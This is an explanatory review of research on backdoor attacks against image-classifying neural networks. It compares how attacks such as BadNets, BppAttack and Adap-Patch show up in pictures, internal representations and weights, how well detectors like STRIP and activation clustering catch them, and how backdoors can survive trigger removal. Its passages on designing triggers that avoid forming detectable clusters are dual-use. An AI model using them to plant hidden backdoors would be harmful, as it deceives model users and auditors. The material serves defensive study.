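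In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take all the training pictures with one label and compare the numbers the network uses to represent them. Real birds activate detectors for wings and beaks, while a patched truck labelled "bird" activates the detector for the patch. If the pictures in a class fall into two separate groups, one of them may be poisoned.

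This check works well against a fixed patch because every poisoned picture activates the same patch detector inside the network, so the network represents the pictures similarly even if one shows a truck and another a cat. The patch's size matters little once the network has learned to respond to it strongly.

The three checks need different things, so a defender may not be able to choose freely among them.

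| Check | What the defender needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | the full model and some clean pictures | large, varied or numerous triggers |
| STRIP | the model's outputs and some clean pictures | patches that blending damages |
| Clustering | the poisoned training set and the model's internal responses | attacks that avoid forming a separate group |

Clustering is therefore of little use to someone who downloads a finished model without its training data. All three checks also struggle with triggers that work only on certain classes. Gao, Xu and colleagues made one that caused pictures from seven CIFAR-10 classes to be labelled "horse" 98.2% of the time, but worked on ships only 19.7% of the time. Blending a triggered bird with a ship can therefore stop the trigger from working, whereas STRIP relies on it still working after blending. The researchers concluded that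 neither STRIP nor Neural Cleanse appears to detect such triggers without examples of triggered pictures.

### Footprints of ten attacks

In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues compared the traces that ten attacks leave in pictures, internal representations and weights. They used four datasets and usually two poisoning rates, which gave 76 backdoored ResNet18 networks for the main analysis. They also tested some attacks on two other types of network.

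For the pictures, they used ten measures, including PSNR, LPIPS and the total absolute change. They used three measures for the representations:

- The silhouette score compares a picture's average distance from its own group, a, with its average distance from the other group, b. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. If poisoned pictures are twice as far from clean ones as from each other, they score 0.5. A score near 0 means the groups overlap.
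- DSWD, the discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance, measures how far triggered pictures as a whole have shifted away from clean ones in the directions that matter for classification.
- CDBI, a class-specific version of the Davies–Bouldin index, compares poisoned pictures from one original class at a time with clean pictures of the target class. It adds the spreads of the two groups and divides by the distance between their centres, so a higher score means more overlap.

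The measures of the weights concern channels, the separate outputs of a layer's filters:

- UCLC is an upper limit on how strongly a channel can react to a change in its input. The study reports the highest value in the network.
- TAC, trigger-activated change, is how much a channel's output changes when the trigger appears.
- TUP combines the two. It divides a channel's TAC by the TAC of the same channel in a clean network, then multiplies by its UCLC. The study averages this over the channels of the last convolutional layer.

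The next table compares four attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate. BppAttack, the only one not introduced earlier, slightly reduces the number of colour levels in a picture. All four attacks succeeded at least 98.5% of the time.

| Measure | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is quieter) | 25.8 | 21.0 | 31.5 | 40.5 |
| LPIPS | 0.0044 | 0.0483 | 0.0043 | 0.0002 |
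| Total absolute change | 13.2 | 230 | 46.5 | 24.6 |
| Silhouette score | 0.507 | 0.473 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| DSWD | 2.01 | 2.05 | 1.83 | 1.91 |
| CDBI (higher is quieter) | 0.574 | 0.738 | 0.641 | 0.640 |
| UCLC | 6.59 | 6.49 | 6.33 | 9.42 |
| TAC | 3.90 | 3.05 | 10.7 | 8.50 |
| TUP | 16.2 | 3.68 | 9.30 | 21.0 |

BadNets made the smallest total change to the picture but formed the most distinct group inside the network, by both the silhouette score and CDBI. BppAttack, whose trigger is almost invisible, had such a close silhouette score that retraining the networks could easily reverse the order. BppAttack also left larger traces in the weights than BadNets by all three measures. An almost invisible trigger can therefore leave internal traces at least as large as those of a patch.

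The separation also depends on the network. In the transformer ViT-Small, the BadNets silhouette score was only 0.263, although the attack still worked every time.

Tajalli and colleagues then ranked all the attacks within each dataset and averaged the results. In this table, 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 is the largest.

| Attack | Trigger | Pictures | Representations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
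| BadNets | patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | blended picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | warp | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | fewer colour levels | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | blended picture | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | computed pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | computed pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
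| DFBA | patch | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

They describe patch and blend attacks as leaving a low to mixed footprint in the images and a high one in both the representations and the weights. This description fits BadNets better than Blend, whose average for the weights is below the scale's midpoint.

BppAttack left the smallest traces in the images, Adap-Patch in the representations and Grond in the weights, so no attack was best on all three. The same attacks came first when Tajalli and colleagues excluded attacks that succeeded less than 60% or 80% of the time. Excluding these matters because a failed backdoor also leaves few traces. On TinyImageNet at 0.3% poisoning, for example, BppAttack had a DSWD of only 0.049 but succeeded just 4.7% of the time.

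### Does hiding a trigger in the picture expose it in the weights?

Within datasets, attacks that changed the picture less had a weak tendency to leave larger traces in the weights (average correlation −0.28).

With only ten attacks, even this weak trend could be due to chance. When Tajalli and colleagues pooled the datasets, the correlation was −0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.07. They calculated the interval by resampling whole attacks, because different versions of one attack are not independent evidence. The evidence is much stronger that measures of the same kind of footprint correlate more with each other than with measures of other kinds. The average correlation was 0.50 higher within kinds than between them, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62.

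TUP's formula may also create part of the negative correlation. It divides by a clean network's response to the trigger, which is normally larger when the trigger changes the picture more. A bolder trigger can therefore get a lower TUP even if the backdoor inside the network is no better hidden.

DFBA is the clearest example of a small patch that leaves large traces in a network's weights. Its image scores improve on larger pictures, but the traces don't shrink. Its UCLC was 17.8 on CIFAR-10 and 18.7 on Imagenette, compared with 6.1 and 5.3 for clean networks. However, DFBA's attacker writes the patch detector into a single channel per layer, so a patch learned from poisoned pictures would not necessarily stand out as much.

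An auditor could miss a backdoor even if it has a large measured footprint, because computing most of these measures requires having the trigger or knowing which pictures are poisoned. Only UCLC can be computed from the weights alone, and it hardly separated BadNets from a clean network on CIFAR-10 (6.59 against 6.09). On CIFAR-100, BadNets scored lower than the clean network. UCLC also varied by about 17% when the researchers retrained the same attack.

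### People and image scores rank patches differently

BadNets ranked fourth for stealth among the ten attacks on the image measures, and DFBA, the other single-patch attack, ranked second. But in the largest human study, people spotted patches about 90% of the time, more often than any other category of trigger.

As in that study, most of the image measures favour a patch because it changes few pixels. Tajalli and colleagues did not test people, and they call their image measures imperfect stand-ins for human perception.

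Both kinds of evidence indicate that warping is less conspicuous than a patch. The internal measures give a separate reason to call patches conspicuous, because those measures would apply even to a patch that nobody saw.

### Patches that avoid forming a separate group

Poisoned pictures cluster because the network links the trigger to a label. Qi and colleagues designed Adap-Patch in 2023 to weaken that link. The attacker uses weaker patches during training than at test time, and leaves the correct labels on some patched training pictures. The network then can't rely on the patch alone, so it represents poisoned pictures more like ordinary ones.

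On CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, Adap-Patch had a silhouette score of 0.254, half that of BadNets, but succeeded only 30.1% of the time. At 0.3% poisoning, it succeeded 92.2% of the time and its silhouette score fell to 0.050, compared with 0.355 for BadNets.

Surprisingly, fewer poisoned pictures worked better. This may be because a higher poisoning rate also brings more patched pictures with correct labels, which teach the network to ignore the patches. But the pattern reversed on CIFAR-100, where the attack succeeded 66.7% of the time at 5% poisoning and only 3.0% at 0.3%. The attack's success rate was above 60% in only two of the eight combinations of dataset and poisoning rate.

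The good result on CIFAR-10 held up when Tajalli and colleagues trained 14 more networks at 0.3% poisoning, some with other target labels. Across all 15 runs, the success rate never fell below 71.5% and the silhouette score never rose above 0.20. But the attack was not well hidden by DSWD, another measure of the representations. Its DSWD in the original run was 1.91, close to the 2.01 of BadNets at 5% poisoning.

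This attack is harder to detect inside the network partly because it uses a more conspicuous trigger. The patches used at test time had a PSNR of 18.2 decibels on CIFAR-10, compared with 25.8 for BadNets, and made more than five times the total change to the picture.

### A score that favours visible patches

In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the apparently opposite conclusion that BadNets blends into a network better than many triggers that are harder to see.

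Their score uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They estimate how much a network's internal representation reveals about the picture and about the network's prediction. They compare these estimates between the target class and the other classes at several stages of training. The score is the average difference, so a lower score means the attack makes the target class stand out less.

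| Setting | BadNets | WaNet | Blend | Label-consistent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, higher poisoning rate | 0.282 | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.528 |
| CIFAR-10, lower poisoning rate | 0.480 | 0.537 | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| SVHN house numbers, higher poisoning rate | 0.532 | 0.583 | 0.615 | 0.493 |

For the first three attacks, the higher rate was 10% of the training set and the lower rate was 1%. For the label-consistent attack, which uses correct labels, the rates were 25% and 10% of the target class.

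Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a patch does well because it leaves the rest of the picture intact. The network keeps information about the truck as well as the patch, so the poisoned pictures remain about as informative as clean ones. Blending damages the whole picture, and the network soon discards most of what is left.

This score doesn't show that BadNets would escape a clustering check. It compares amounts of information, and two well-separated groups of pictures can contain normal amounts. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' plots, the BadNets pictures form a distinct cluster early in training and stay separate, so the results don't contradict the silhouette scores. The score also can't serve as a detector by itself, because computing it requires knowing which pictures are poisoned.

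### Removing the trigger but not the backdoor

Finding the patch may not make the network safe. Abad, Franch and colleagues reported in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026) that other patterns can still force the target label after a defence has disabled the original trigger.

Subtracting the network's average representation of clean pictures from its average representation of the same pictures with the trigger gives the direction in which the trigger moves the representations. Moving the representations of clean CIFAR-10 pictures in that direction, by about 60% of the distance the trigger usually moves them, raised the average probability of the target label from 7% to about 90% without adding a patch.

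They then look for faint changes to a picture that produce the target label and move the picture's representation in that direction. The table shows the results after two repair methods, BAN and NAD, on CIFAR-10 networks backdoored with a 3 by 3 white BadNets square. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate a clean network.

| Repair | Success with the original patch | Success with new patterns |
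|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| BAN | 11.7% | 80.9% |
| NAD | 8.9% | 63.4% |

With ten classes, the original patch did little better than chance after either repair. Testing with only that patch would suggest that the backdoor was gone.

These results are weaker evidence for a surviving backdoor than they look, because small calculated changes can also fool networks that never had one. Abad, Franch and colleagues checked that the original triggers fail on clean networks, but they report no such test for the newly calculated patterns, so it is unclear how much of the 80.9% and 63.4% comes from the backdoor and how much from the ordinary weakness that evasion attacks exploit.

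The new patterns are also much less convenient for an attacker than a patch. They spread over the whole picture, and the attacker has to use the model to calculate a separate one for each picture. They would not help an attacker who can only put a sticker on a sign.
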